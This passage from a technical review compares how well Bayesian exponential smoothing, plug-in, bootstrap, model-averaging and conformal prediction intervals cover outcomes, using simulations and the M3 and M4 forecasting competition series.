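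Dawid also showed that if the model contains the true process and the prior excludes no parameter values, then under weak conditions the forecasts will be calibrated in the long run. Clear evidence of miscalibration over a long test therefore discredits the model. He admitted that replacing the model for this reason is incoherent and does not guarantee better forecasts. A forecaster can avoid part of this conflict by allowing for possible problems in the original model, for example with t-distributed errors or a variance that changes over time. Ordinary Bayesian updating then widens the intervals when misses accumulate.

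## Coverage measured in simulations and on real series

A simulation can show how much parameter averaging improves coverage when the model is correct, because the experimenter knows how the data were generated. On real series, coverage also depends on every other source of error. Snyder and colleagues ran a simulation in 1997, and three later studies applied Bayesian exponential smoothing to the 3,003 series of the M3 forecasting competition.

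### Simulated Holt-Winters series

Snyder and colleagues generated series from the additive Holt-Winters model, starting at a level of 100 with growth of 2 per period. They varied the length of the series, the size of the seasonal swing, σ (5 or 20) and the smoothing parameters (α, β, γ), which were (0, 0, 0), (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) or (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). They generated ten series for each of 36 combinations for quarterly data and 24 for monthly data. For each series they computed 90, 95 and 99 per cent intervals for every period up to two years ahead.

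Of the four methods compared, the plug-in interval and a rule of thumb from a textbook by Bowerman and O'Connell ignore parameter uncertainty. The linear approximation allows for error in the smoothing parameters, and the Bayesian simulation allows for error in σ as well.

The performance measure is the coverage index, which is an interval's coverage divided by its nominal level. A 95 per cent interval that contains 76 per cent of outcomes has an index of 80 per cent. The index must come from many simulated outcomes for each interval, since a single outcome could give a coverage of only 0 or 100 per cent. It therefore measures conditional coverage. The table gives the average index over all horizons and nominal levels, in per cent.

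| Series | Observations | Rule of thumb | Plug-in | Linear approximation | Bayesian simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 16 | 65 | 68 | 84 | 89 |
| Quarterly | 36 | 81 | 83 | 89 | 91 |
| Quarterly | 72 | 90 | 92 | 95 | 95 |
| Monthly | 36 | 41 | 76 | 83 | 96 |
| Monthly | 72 | 76 | 90 | 93 | 95 |

For quarterly data, the Bayesian simulation's advantage over the plug-in method falls from 21 percentage points with 16 observations to 8 with 36 and 3 with 72, roughly the 1/n pattern expected in theory for the plug-in method's coverage error. Each row averages 120 simulated series, and the spread that Snyder and colleagues report suggests that the standard error of each average is at most about 2 points. The differences for short series are therefore far too large to be due to chance.

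For quarterly data, averaged over all three lengths, the nominal 95 per cent Bayesian intervals covered about 86 per cent of outcomes, compared with 76 per cent for the plug-in intervals. For monthly data the figures were 90 and 78 per cent.

The linear approximation closes most of the gap for the 16-quarter series but only about a third of it for the 36-month series, probably because its forecast horizon is longer. Over 24 months, draws with a large β widen the forecast distribution far more than the point estimate does, and only the simulation includes those draws.

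The average of 96 for the 36-month series also combines intervals that were much too wide with others that were much too narrow. Half of the Bayesian intervals in that group contained every simulated outcome. Even a correct 99 per cent interval would almost never do so over the 1,000 iterations that Snyder and colleagues used, so these intervals were too wide. The plug-in intervals, however, were more often much too narrow. A quarter of them had an index of 55 or less, compared with 85 or less for the Bayesian intervals.

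Coverage also depended on the horizon and on the true parameters. In quarterly data, the Bayesian index fell from 97 one quarter ahead to 88 eight quarters ahead, and the plug-in index fell from 88 to 78. With all smoothing parameters equal to zero, the Bayesian index was 97 for quarterly data and 99 for monthly data. The method replaces negative values with zero, so when the true value is zero a draw can err only upwards, which widens the intervals. With α = 0.8, the index was 86 for quarterly data and 90 for monthly data.

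The method approximates the posterior as normal and fixes the starting states, and both shortcuts affect these results. Snyder and colleagues set the starting states by Winters' rule of thumb from the first three years of data, which is all the data in a 36-month series. A full posterior would have accounted for error in the seasonal starting values, which would probably have widened the intervals for the shortest quarterly series, where the coverage shortfall was largest.

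They also repeated the experiment with outliers by drawing one innovation in five from a normal distribution with four times the usual variance. The index hardly changed for any method. This result is weak evidence that non-normal errors are harmless, because the contamination was mild. If the overall variance is known, a normal 95 per cent interval covers 94.6 per cent of outcomes from this mixture, and a 99 per cent interval covers 97.8 per cent.

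### Coverage on the M3 series

M3 consists of 645 yearly, 756 quarterly and 1,428 monthly series, plus 174 "other" series that have none of these frequencies. Forecasters use the earlier observations to predict the last six in each yearly series, the last eight in each quarterly or "other" series, and the last eighteen in each monthly series. Each series has only one forecast origin, so a coverage figure for M3 describes how a method performs across many series.

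Bermúdez, Segura and Vercher avoided both of the 1997 shortcuts. Their acceptance sampler draws the smoothing parameters from their exact posterior and integrates over the starting states. They tested the intervals on all 3,003 series and published the results in 2010. According to Smyl and colleagues, the point forecasts were comparable to those of the best methods in the competition and the intervals were close to the empirical ones. Corberán Vallet, whose thesis Bermúdez and Vercher supervised, also writes that the empirical coverage was close to the nominal level. Neither account gives percentages, so it is unclear whether coverage was good in every category or only on average.

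That distinction matters in the two later studies. Smyl and colleagues report the share of outcomes below the 1, 5, 95 and 99 per cent points of the forecast distribution. The coverage of the 90 per cent interval is the share below the 95 per cent point minus the share below the 5 per cent point. Their benchmark is automatic exponential smoothing from the R package forecast. Zaborowski and colleagues describe the program as choosing among 15 models by a criterion that penalises extra parameters, then computing a normal interval from the variance of future innovations. It is therefore a plug-in method with model selection.

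Long and colleagues report the same columns for their revised model and Gibbs sampler. The table gives the coverage of 90 per cent intervals for their version with changing error variance, with the mean scaled interval score (MSIS) of those intervals in brackets. A lower MSIS is better.

| Series | Automatic exponential smoothing | Smyl and colleagues | Long and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 79.2% (21.80) | 85.2% (17.38) | 89.2% (16.47) |
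| Quarterly | 81.5% (7.99) | 78.4% (7.64) | 84.4% (7.19) |
| Monthly | 87.1% (5.17) | 87.3% (5.10) | 90.0% (5.22) |
| Other | 88.4% (10.93) | 92.9% (10.69) | 92.8% (10.51) |
| All | 85.4% (9.79) | 85.9% (8.70) | 89.1% (8.44) |

The bottom row for Long and colleagues weights their four categories as Smyl and colleagues do. Overall coverage counts every forecast equally, so monthly series, with eighteen forecasts each, account for 69 per cent of the weight. Overall MSIS counts every series equally.

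Overall, the first Bayesian model covered half a percentage point more than automatic exponential smoothing, a difference too small to matter. On yearly series it covered six points more. This gap is several times its sampling error, even if the six forecasts for each series carry no more information than one. The yearly series are a fifth of the data but account for about 87 per cent of the improvement in MSIS. They are the shortest series, with 14 to 41 observations for fitting, so parameter uncertainty should matter most for them.

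The difference is larger at higher nominal levels. On yearly series, the 98 per cent interval of automatic exponential smoothing missed 12 per cent of outcomes, against 5 per cent for Smyl and colleagues and about 2 per cent for Long and colleagues. Outcomes should exceed the upper limit of a 90 per cent interval 5 per cent of the time, but they did so 13.6 per cent of the time for automatic exponential smoothing, 8.6 per cent for Smyl and colleagues and 5.9 per cent for Long and colleagues.

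On the quarterly series, by contrast, the first Bayesian model's intervals covered three percentage points fewer outcomes than the benchmark's. Its forecast distributions were often too high, with 11.8 per cent of outcomes below the 5 per cent quantile. Its MSIS was still better because its intervals were narrower and its point forecasts were closer to the outcomes.

Smyl and colleagues also computed the benchmark's intervals by simulation, still with a single set of parameter estimates, and found them even narrower than those from the formulas.

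### When the narrower interval wins most comparisons

Long and colleagues also ranked the two Bayesian models on each series by their 98 per cent MSIS. The average rank was 1.17 for the older model and 1.83 for the new model with changing variance, where 1 is better, so the older model scored better on about 83 per cent of the series. However, the new model had the better average score in every category except monthly.

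Long and colleagues attribute the conflict to the monthly series, which make up almost half of M3, but these cannot be the whole explanation. Even if the older model won on every monthly series, it must also have won on about two-thirds of the others to reach 83 per cent.

The scoring rule explains this better. If no outcome falls outside either interval, the score is simply the width, so the narrower interval wins. With a correct 98 per cent interval, at least 88 per cent of yearly series, with six forecasts each, should have no misses, as should at least 64 per cent of monthly series, with eighteen forecasts each. An interval that is somewhat too narrow will therefore win on most series and lose heavily on a few. Ranking ignores the size of those losses, but a planner bears them in full. The average MSIS is the better guide here, even though a few series can dominate it.

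Correct coverage does not guarantee a better score either. On monthly series, the intervals of Long and colleagues covered exactly 90.0 per cent, compared with 87.3 per cent for the older model, but their MSIS was 2 per cent worse. The extra width raised the MSIS slightly more than the avoided misses lowered it.

### The same model fitted both ways

The comparisons so far changed the model and the fitting method together. Smyl and colleagues varied them separately for non-seasonal data. They fitted the ordinary linear-trend model by maximum likelihood in the forecast package and by MCMC in Stan, then did the same with their own local and global trend model. The table gives the 90 per cent MSIS and, in brackets, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which is the average absolute error of the point forecasts divided by the same factor as in MSIS.

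| Series | Model | Maximum likelihood | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | Linear trend | 28.66 (3.07) | 21.76 (2.81) |
| Yearly | Local and global trend | 27.77 (3.29) | 17.38 (2.48) |
| Other | Linear trend | 11.37 (1.95) | 12.96 (2.09) |
| Other | Local and global trend | 15.82 (2.13) | 10.69 (1.72) |

On yearly series, Bayesian fitting lowered the MSIS of the linear-trend model by 24 per cent, but on the "other" series it raised it by 14 per cent. The "other" series have 63 to 96 observations, enough that averaging over the parameters should change the intervals very little. For simple smoothing with α = 0.3 and 80 observations, the earlier formula gives an interval eight periods ahead less than 2 per cent wider than the plug-in interval. Uncertainty about a trend would widen the interval further, but the point forecasts also got worse, which averaging alone would hardly cause. The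 loss probably comes from the priors or differences between the two programs.

The large gain on yearly series only made up for a weak starting point. At the 90 per cent level, the Bayesian linear-trend model scored 21.76 and automatic exponential smoothing, which can choose a different model for each series, scored 21.80. A forecaster who already uses automatic selection would have gained almost nothing at that level by switching to the Bayesian model. At the 98 per cent level, the scores were 48.85 for the Bayesian model and 50.49 for automatic selection.

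Bayesian fitting made a much greater difference for the more flexible model. With maximum likelihood, switching to this model barely helped on yearly series and made the intervals much worse on the "other" series. With Bayesian fitting, the same switch improved the score in both categories. The model has about ten unknowns, and some yearly series have only 14 observations, so maximum likelihood can easily settle on extreme parameter values. The benefits of the new model and the Bayesian fit therefore can't be added, because the model is only useful if its parameters are kept away from such extremes.

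No such pair exists for seasonal data, which make up 2,184 of the 3,003 series. The model closest to the seasonal version has additive errors and multiplicative seasons, but the forecast package does not allow it because its computation is unstable. Smyl and colleagues used a model with percentage errors instead, so their seasonal comparison changes both the model and the method.

### Which part of the gain comes from what

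Better point forecasts can lower the MSIS even when the intervals represent uncertainty no better. Dividing MSIS by MASE roughly corrects for this. For normal errors with a known standard deviation, the expected score of a correct 90 per cent interval is 5.2 times the expected absolute error. Higher ratios mean that the intervals fit the errors less well, although differences between series also raise the ratio.

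| Series | Automatic exponential smoothing | Smyl and colleagues | Long and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 7.6 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Quarterly | 6.8 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Monthly | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| Other | 6.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

The intervals themselves improve only on yearly series. In the other three categories, when a Bayesian model has the better interval score, it is mostly because its point forecasts are closer to the outcomes. On monthly series, the model of Long and colleagues has closer point forecasts than automatic exponential smoothing but a slightly worse interval score, 5.22 against 5.17. In the paired test on yearly series, the ratio for the linear-trend model falls from 9.3 with maximum likelihood to 7.7 with Bayesian fitting. Better point forecasts account for about a third of the reduction in MSIS, and better-sized intervals account for the rest.

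Parameter averaging could plausibly produce much of this yearly improvement. Suppose the true model is a straight-line trend estimated from 20 observations. Six periods ahead, a 90 per cent plug-in interval covers only about 82 per cent of outcomes, even with σ corrected for the degrees of freedom, because it treats the line as known and uses normal instead of t quantiles. Automatic exponential smoothing covered 79.2 per cent on yearly M3 series, so estimation error alone could explain most of a shortfall of that size.

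Averaging is not enough, however. Long and colleagues also ran their sampler with a constant error variance. That version averages over all its parameters and has t-distributed errors, yet its 90 per cent intervals covered only 83.0 per cent of yearly outcomes. When the error variance could change with the level, coverage rose to 89.2 per cent and the MSIS fell from 19.36 to 16.47. (Their constant-variance row for monthly series is unusable, because it puts more outcomes below the 95 per cent point than below the 99 per cent point.)

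Smyl and colleagues found the same when they removed one feature of their model at a time. The table gives the MSIS for the yearly series and for all of M3.

| Version of the model | Yearly, 90% | Yearly, 98% | All, 90% | All, 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 17.38 | 32.64 | 8.70 | 15.89 |
| Without global trend | 17.52 | 29.07 | 9.34 | 16.07 |
| Constant error variance | 20.52 | 47.90 | 9.54 | 19.81 |
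| Normal errors | 17.24 | 32.36 | 8.74 | 16.11 |

Many yearly series grow several-fold during the sample, and their errors grow with them. A constant σ averages the small early errors with the large recent ones, so the intervals are too narrow at the start of the forecast. Letting σ grow with the series improved the 98 per cent score by about a third on yearly series. This is a change to the model, so a plug-in method can also include it. Automatic exponential smoothing already offers errors proportional to the level, but not errors that grow more slowly than the level, which the Bayesian models allow.

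Heavier tails made little difference in this test. With normal errors, the overall MSIS was only 0.5 per cent worse at the 90 per cent level and 1.4 per cent worse at the 98 per cent level, and it was slightly better on yearly series. Yet Long and colleagues attribute their wider intervals to the tails. Their sampler allows the degrees of freedom of the t distribution to range from 1.6 to 1,000, and they consider the range in the Stan version too limited.

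The evidence for this explanation is mixed. It fits the quarterly series, where even the constant-variance version covered 82.1 per cent, compared with 78.4 per cent for the Stan model. But on yearly series, the constant-variance version covered less than the Stan model, although it used the same wide range of tails as on quarterly series. Long and colleagues also changed the error variance formula and several priors, and they did not test the wider range separately. The wider range may well have contributed, but the size of its effect is unknown.

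The effect of the prior is the hardest to separate, because in short series a prior can improve the point forecasts as well as the intervals. Snyder and colleagues avoid this problem in their simulation because their approximate posterior is centred on the maximum likelihood estimates, apart from the truncation at zero, so the gain in coverage comes from allowing for estimation error. Separating the effect of the prior from the effect of averaging over the posterior on real data would require a third forecast, a plug-in at the posterior mean. Comparing it with the maximum likelihood plug-in would mostly measure the effect of the prior, and comparing it with the full posterior predictive distribution would measure the effect of averaging. Neither Smyl and colleagues nor Long and colleagues report such a forecast.

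Smyl and colleagues attribute their good results mostly to the flexible functions for the trend and the size of the errors. The ablation results support this explanation for the comparison with automatic exponential smoothing, while the paired test shows that the functions need Bayesian fitting to work.

The model may also perform somewhat worse on new data. The outcomes of M3 have been public since 2000, and Smyl and colleagues chose their parameter limits partly because those limits gave good forecasts. They also dropped the local trend from the seasonal model after preliminary experiments. If they made these choices using M3, its test periods are not entirely new data for the model.

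### Evidence from other data

Corberán Vallet's analysis of hotel guests in three Spanish provinces shows how one unusual year can make a Bayesian forecast much less accurate. Corberán Vallet fitted a Holt-Winters model to data for 2001 to 2005 and used it to forecast 2006. The average error, as a percentage of the average of forecast and outcome, rose from 9.4 in the fitting period to 35.0 in 2006 in Valencia, from 6.2 to 17.6 in Alicante, and only from 9.3 to 10.1 in Castellón. Corberán Vallet describes 2006 as atypical and suggests that the America's Cup regattas may have caused the jump in Valencia. Twelve months affected by the same event are weak evidence about long-run coverage, but they do show a source of error that the posterior for the smoothing parameters does not account for.

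*Foundation or Formula?*, a simulation study from October 2026, gives new evidence on the plug-in method. It compares TimesFM-3, a forecasting model that Google trained in advance on other series, with automatic exponential smoothing and other classical methods, using data simulated from nine processes at four lengths. At 24 observations, the 60 and 80 per cent intervals of the classical methods covered too few outcomes, but from 96 observations they reached or exceeded the nominal levels. This pattern agrees with that of Snyder and colleagues, although not every process in the new study matches the fitted model.

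Average coverage again hid large errors in individual combinations of process and length, where the coverage of automatic exponential smoothing was on average 10 percentage points away from its nominal level, compared with 4.7 points for TimesFM-3. When the level of a series shifted abruptly, the classical 80 per cent intervals covered between 96.6 and 99.9 per cent of outcomes, because the shift inflated the estimated variance. Averaging over parameters cannot correct this excess width and would usually increase it. TimesFM-3 also had the lowest interval score in 22 of the 36 combinations. The comparison includes no Bayesian exponential smoothing model, so it does not show how much posterior draws would have reduced the shortfall at 24 observations.

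Coverage needs to be read alongside a second measure, as the radiotherapy data of Boyd and Tomé show. Twenty treatments ahead, the average width of their 95 per cent intervals, on a normalised scale, ranged from about 0.02 to 0.23 depending on the method and the value of α. A larger α widens the interval through the variance formula, whether or not it tracks the patient's dose better, so Boyd and Tomé do not use coverage to choose α. An interval score would penalise the extra width, and a posterior for α would weight the candidate values by how well they forecast each patient's earlier doses. Each patient has only a few weeks of treatment, and Snyder and colleagues found that averaging helps most in short series of this kind.

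## Errors that parameter averaging does not cover, and other ways to build intervals

On the M3 data, much of the gain in the Bayesian intervals came from letting the error variance grow with the series, which a plug-in forecaster could also do. *Calculating Interval Forecasts* (Chatfield, 1993) gives five reasons why intervals come out too narrow, and having to estimate the parameters is only one of them. The other four are non-normal innovations, outliers, a wrongly chosen model and a process that changes. Posterior averaging cannot correct these because every draw comes from the same model. A forecaster can extend the model to allow for unusual innovations, or average over several smoothing models. A sudden change after the forecast origin is harder to allow for, since the data may contain no sign of it.

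In R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), Rob Hyndman describes tests published in 2002 in which nominal 95 per cent intervals from exponential smoothing covered between 71 and 87 per cent of held-out values. With 50 observations and a constant level, estimation error lowers the plug-in interval's coverage by about one percentage point, so it explains little of such a shortfall, though it explains more when a seasonal model has only a few years of data. Similarly, Chatfield's 1998 chapter concludes that estimation error usually matters less than a wrong model or outliers, but can be substantial below about 50 observations, especially for models with many parameters at long horizons.

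### The parametric bootstrap

A forecaster can allow for estimated parameters without a prior. Snyder and Grose (1996), in *Business Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing*, did so by simulating the whole forecasting exercise:

1. Fit the model to the real series by maximum likelihood.
2. Simulate a series of $n+h$ observations from the fitted model, with new normal innovations.
3. Refit the model to the first $n$ simulated observations and forecast the other $h$.
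4. Record the forecast errors.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a thousand times, and add the 2.5 and 97.5 per cent points of the recorded errors to the original point forecast.

The refit in step 3 accounts for estimation error, because each simulated series gives slightly different smoothing parameters and starting states. Snyder and Grose compared this method with two others. One draws new innovations from the fitted model's residuals instead of a normal distribution. The other approximates estimation error from the curvature of the sum of squared errors, and treats any smoothing parameter estimated at zero as known to be zero. They simulated 1,000 series for each setting and computed the coverage index as a percentage.

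| Model | Observations | Resampled residuals | Curvature approximation | Parametric bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 30 | 96.4 | 97.8 | 99.0 |
| Level | 50 | 97.3 | 98.3 | 98.8 |
| Level | 200 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Trend | 20 | 84.5 | 85.7 | 90.7 |
| Trend | 30 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.6 |
| Trend | 50 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 98.6 |

The parametric bootstrap did best throughout, but with 20 observations and a trend, its 95 per cent interval covered only about 86 per cent of outcomes (an index of 90.7). Resampling residuals did worst, probably because a simulated innovation can never exceed the largest of the 20 residuals. Heavy-tailed innovations hardly changed the results. The study has no plug-in interval, so it does not measure how much refitting helps, and its longest horizon is five periods.

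Part of the remaining shortfall comes from σ. The simulated series all use the same maximum likelihood estimate of σ, which is too small on average, and the recorded errors do not reflect uncertainty about it. For a constant level and 20 observations, the bootstrap interval covers 92.9 per cent of outcomes, compared with 92.2 per cent for the plug-in interval and 95 per cent for the Student t interval. In this case, dividing each recorded error by the σ estimated from its own simulated series and multiplying by the original estimate would reproduce the t interval.

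The bootstrap also differs from the posterior when an estimate lies at the edge of its range. If the estimate of α is 0, the level never moves in any simulated series, and the interval hardly widens with the horizon. A posterior for the same data also gives weight to positive values of α. If the posterior average of α² is 0.01, the noise term 24 weeks ahead is 1.23σ² instead of σ², and the interval is about 11 per cent wider.

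The bootstrap is also not always much faster than MCMC. A maximum likelihood fit took 0.01 seconds on the yearly M3 series, so 1,000 refits would take ten seconds, compared with 14 seconds for sampling the same trend model in Stan.

### Non-normal innovations and outliers

Averaging over σ gives the forecast distribution heavier tails, but this effect fades as data accumulate. So if the real innovations are skewed or heavy-tailed, the model needs an error distribution with that shape. Replacing normal errors with t-distributed ones made little difference on the M3 data. The choice of error distribution matters far more for products that often have no sales.

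In *fable.intermittent*, Damato, Zambon and colleagues (2026) compared eleven methods on four collections of intermittent demand series, including one of spare parts for the Royal Air Force in which 90 per cent of the monthly values are zero. They scored quantile forecasts with a penalty that is lowest on average for the true quantile. For the 97.5 per cent quantile of daily pasta sales, exponential smoothing with a negative binomial distribution, which allows occasional large counts, scored 0.135. A Bayesian method with the same type of distribution scored 0.158, and another based on the Poisson distribution, which has a lighter tail, scored 0.207. On monthly demand for car parts, the same three methods scored 0.117, 0.117 and 0.144. In both cases, the error distribution made more difference than whether the method updated a prior. No method scored best on all four collections, and simple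 distributions fitted to past demand without smoothing were hard to beat when the history was short or very sparse.

In models with a single source of error, an outlier also distorts the level. Suppose a shop that normally sells 100 units sells 150 in the last week because of a one-off bulk order. With α = 0.3, the level and every later forecast rise by 15. Assuming heavy-tailed errors reduces that week's influence on the estimates of α and σ, but the level equation still adds α times the full innovation in every posterior draw. If α has a posterior standard deviation of 0.1, the current level has a standard deviation of about 5 units across draws, which widens the interval slightly but leaves it centred too high.

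Chatfield notes that outliers close to the forecast origin can disproportionately affect both point forecasts and intervals. A model can account for them only if it has a separate term for shocks that leave the level unchanged. Chatfield cites Barnett, Kohn and Sheather, who used MCMC to estimate the parameters of autoregressive models and detect outliers at the same time. A planner who knows that a bulk order caused an outlier can remove it from the data.

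### Uncertainty about the model

Forecasters usually choose a model by how well it fits and then compute the interval as if they had known the model from the start. Chatfield calls this illogical, since anyone who searches for a model is admitting that they don't know the right one. The search also makes the chosen model look better than it is. In an example with neural networks fitted to the airline passenger data, the standard deviation of the one-step errors was about twice as large on new data as in the fitting period. A normal 95 per cent interval based on the fitting period would cover only about 67 per cent of outcomes.

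Chatfield's main illustration comes from Draper, who examined forecasts of the 1990 oil price from ten econometric models, all based on data up to 1980. The forecasts differed widely, and none of the ten intervals contained the actual price. Draper attributed only about 20 per cent of the total forecast variance to uncertainty about the future under the chosen model, the only part that a standard interval includes.

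Bayesian model averaging extends the posterior predictive distribution to several models $M_1, \dots, M_K$:

$$p(\tilde y \mid y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\tilde y \mid y, M_k)\,p(M_k \mid y), \qquad p(M_k \mid y) \propto p(M_k)\int p(y \mid \theta, M_k)\,p(\theta \mid M_k)\,d\theta.$$

A model's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times its marginal likelihood, which is the average density the model gives to the observed data over its own prior. Suppose a level model forecasts sales of 100 twelve weeks ahead with variance 199, a trend model forecasts 124 with variance 524, and their posterior probabilities are 60 and 40 per cent. The weighted average of the two variances is 329, and the disagreement between the two forecasts adds 0.6 × 0.4 × 24² = 138. The total variance is 467, more than twice the 199 that a forecaster would report after selecting only the level model.

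These model probabilities depend on the priors much more than an ordinary posterior does. The trend model needs a prior for the starting growth rate. If that prior is much wider than the range the data support, doubling its width roughly halves the model's marginal likelihood, which would lower its probability from 40 to 25 per cent in a comparison with one other model. With an infinitely wide flat prior, the comparison is meaningless. The method also spreads probability only over the models on the list. Had Draper averaged the ten oil models, the result would still have omitted anything that all ten left out.

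Bagging (bootstrap aggregating) varies the model without any priors. Petropoulos, Hyndman and Bergmeir (2018), in *Exploring the sources of uncertainty*, transform a series to stabilise its variance and split it into trend, season and remainder. They resample the remainder in blocks, to keep neighbouring values together, and add the trend and season back. They make 99 new series, let an automatic program choose and fit a model for each, and average the forecasts. For one monthly series with 126 observations, the program chose the same model as for the original data in only 27 of the 99 new series. When they fitted that model to all 99, the estimate of α ranged from 0.24 to 0.68, compared with 0.39 for the original data.

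To find out why bagging helps, they varied one component at a time on 4,004 competition series. The table gives the average point forecast error, as a percentage of the average of forecast and outcome.

| What varies | Exponential smoothing | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one selected model) | 13.90 | 14.71 |
| Data, model and parameters (bagging) | 13.70 | 14.04 |
| Model only | 13.65 | 13.99 |
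| Parameters only | 13.76 | 14.45 |
| Data only | 13.95 | 14.48 |

Varying the model alone did slightly better than full bagging, and varying the parameters alone gave about half the improvement or less. For exponential smoothing, fitting all the candidate models to the original series and weighting them by a criterion of fit did better still, with an error of 13.60, and needed no resampling. The yearly M3 series, which are short, were an exception. On these, varying only the parameters of exponential smoothing gave the lowest error, 16.56, compared with 17.11 for a single model and 17.15 for varying only the model.

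Petropoulos and colleagues did not compare intervals. The spread of the 100 bagged forecasts cannot serve as a prediction interval, because it shows only how much the forecasts differ from one another. To get an interval, the forecaster would have to simulate future innovations from each fitted model and pool the paths, as with posterior draws. Even then, the interval would probably understate uncertainty about the trend, because all the resampled series share the trend extracted from the original.

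### Intervals from past forecast errors

A forecaster can build intervals from the errors a method has actually made, without modelling each source of error. Chatfield describes an early example from 1971, in which Williams and Goodman forecast the number of business telephone lines from successive origins and used percentiles of the errors to set the limits. The errors looked more like a gamma distribution than a normal one, and the limits reflected this automatically.

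Conformal prediction adds a coverage guarantee to this idea. It assumes that the past errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The next absolute error is then equally likely to take any rank among the $k+1$ absolute errors, so an interval that extends the largest past absolute error on each side of the forecast contains the outcome with probability at least $k/(k+1)$. This holds even if the forecasting model is badly wrong. A 95 per cent interval needs at least 19 past errors, since 19/20 is 0.95.

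Software that uses fewer errors produces intervals that cover too few outcomes, as this formula implies. *pyconformal* (2026) tests automatic exponential smoothing on a series of river data. The forecasting package's own nominal 90 per cent conformal intervals covered 63.4 per cent of outcomes with the default two calibration windows, close to the two-thirds that two past errors can support. With ten windows they covered 79.5 per cent. Recalibrating at every forecast origin on all the errors known by then, separately for each horizon, brought coverage to 90.0 per cent. In a wider benchmark, *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), four conformal methods and ordinary parametric intervals met a 90 per cent target, while three other conformal methods fell short.

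Zaborowski and colleagues ran the largest test that includes exponential smoothing. They took 14,407 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, cut each to its last 324 months, and forecast the final twelve months at horizons of 1 to 12. The benchmark was the normal distribution that the R package forecast produces. They compared it with four ways of turning past errors into a forecast distribution:

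- Historical simulation adds the percentiles of past errors to the point forecast.
- Their conformal method does the same with absolute errors, which gives symmetric intervals.
- Quantile regression estimates each quantile as a linear function of the point forecast.
- GARCH lets the error variance depend on recent squared errors.

Each method used either in-sample residuals or out-of-sample one-step forecast errors from earlier origins. The table shows the improvement over the benchmark in the continuous ranked probability score for exponential smoothing.

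| Method | In-sample errors | Out-of-sample errors |
|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 3.25% | 1.76% |
| Conformal prediction | 3.14% | 1.79% |
| Quantile regression | 0.52% | 2.30% |
| GARCH | 0.21% | 0.02% |

They did the same for ARIMA and for the Theta method, which combines simple smoothing with a trend. Every variant beat its benchmark on average, and the largest gain was 4.6 per cent, for quantile regression on Theta forecasts. Using in-sample errors gave better results in 11 of the 12 comparisons. This is surprising because fitting makes residuals smaller than real forecast errors.

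The explanation probably lies in how Zaborowski and colleagues set the width. For in-sample errors, they rescale the distribution at each horizon so that its standard deviation matches the model's formula, which already has a degrees-of-freedom correction, so the residuals determine only its centre and shape. Historical simulation, which can shift the centre, gained almost the same amount as the symmetric conformal method, which cannot, so most of the gain seems to come from the shape. For instance, a few large errors in 26 years of data inflate σ, and a normal curve with that σ is too wide in the middle. The out-of-sample variants also used 72 fewer errors.

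In-sample post-processing repeats any error in the formula for how uncertainty grows with the horizon, because the formula sets the width. The study reports no coverage rates, and the continuous ranked probability score is not very sensitive to the tails. The study also includes no Bayesian method. A posterior predictive distribution with t-distributed errors would capture some of the same shape from the data, but nobody has compared the two approaches on these series.

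### Changes in the process

Exponential smoothing with a positive α allows the level to drift gradually, but Chatfield doubts that any way of computing intervals is likely to succeed when the underlying structure changes abruptly. For example, Snyder and Grose applied the parametric bootstrap to Malaysian income per head from 1962 to 1994, and their 90 per cent interval for 1998 ran from about 4,675 to 5,280 US dollars. The Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998 then pushed income in dollars far below the lower limit.

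Adaptive conformal methods respond to such shifts only after they happen, by widening the interval after a miss and narrowing it a little after each hit. When the size of the series jumped in a simulation in *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026), coverage fell temporarily under all six adaptive methods tested. When the series later shrank again, some methods' intervals stayed too wide for a long period. The long-run average can hide such episodes. In an example for New South Wales, *conformalForecast* (2026) shows coverage close to 90 per cent over the whole test, but coverage over a rolling window of 100 intervals fluctuated considerably.

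A shift within the sample makes the classical intervals too wide, as happened in *Foundation or Formula?*. The intervals from TimesFM-3, the pretrained model, were about half as wide and covered 83 to 89 per cent of outcomes at a nominal 80 per cent. Through training on many other series, it may have learned how series usually behave after a jump.

A Bayesian model can include future breaks if the forecaster specifies how often they occur. Suppose the shop's level has a 2 per cent chance each week of jumping by a random amount with a standard deviation of 40 units. Over twelve weeks, the jumps add 12 × 0.02 × 40² = 384 to the forecast variance, raising it from 199 to 583. A single series rarely contains enough breaks to estimate their frequency, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior. That prior could come from the history of other shops, or from knowing that a competitor plans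 to open next door.

### Choosing a method

A retailer with many thousands of long series has little reason to sample from a posterior. With 312 months of data and α = 0.3, uncertainty about α widens an interval twelve months ahead by about half a per cent. Historical simulation takes a fifth of a millisecond per series once the model is fitted, and on M4 series of this length it improved the forecast distributions of exponential smoothing by 3 per cent. It also corrects the shape of the distribution without anyone having to identify why the shape was wrong.

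With only 36 months of data, the posterior has the advantage over conformal intervals. If the first fit uses 24 months, the remaining year provides twelve errors one month ahead and a single error twelve months ahead, so the forecaster cannot build a 95 per cent conformal interval from that series at any horizon. Zaborowski and colleagues expect post-processing to help less when there are fewer observations. The posterior needs no record of past forecasts, and it can use outside knowledge, for example that similar products sell twice as much in December. Allowing for uncertainty in the estimated parameters also matters most when the series is short.

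Methods that simulate whole paths are better suited to forecasting totals over several periods. A forecaster can apply conformal prediction to twelve-week totals, but collecting 19 non-overlapping totals takes 228 weeks of forecasts. Simulating paths is as easy with the parametric bootstrap as with the posterior, so for totals the choice between them depends on the priors and on whether any parameter estimate lies at a boundary.

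Conformal and Bayesian methods differ less when the forecaster pools information across products. Conformal methods can use errors from similar series, and a Bayesian model can give similar products a shared prior. Either way, the forecaster has to judge which products are similar.

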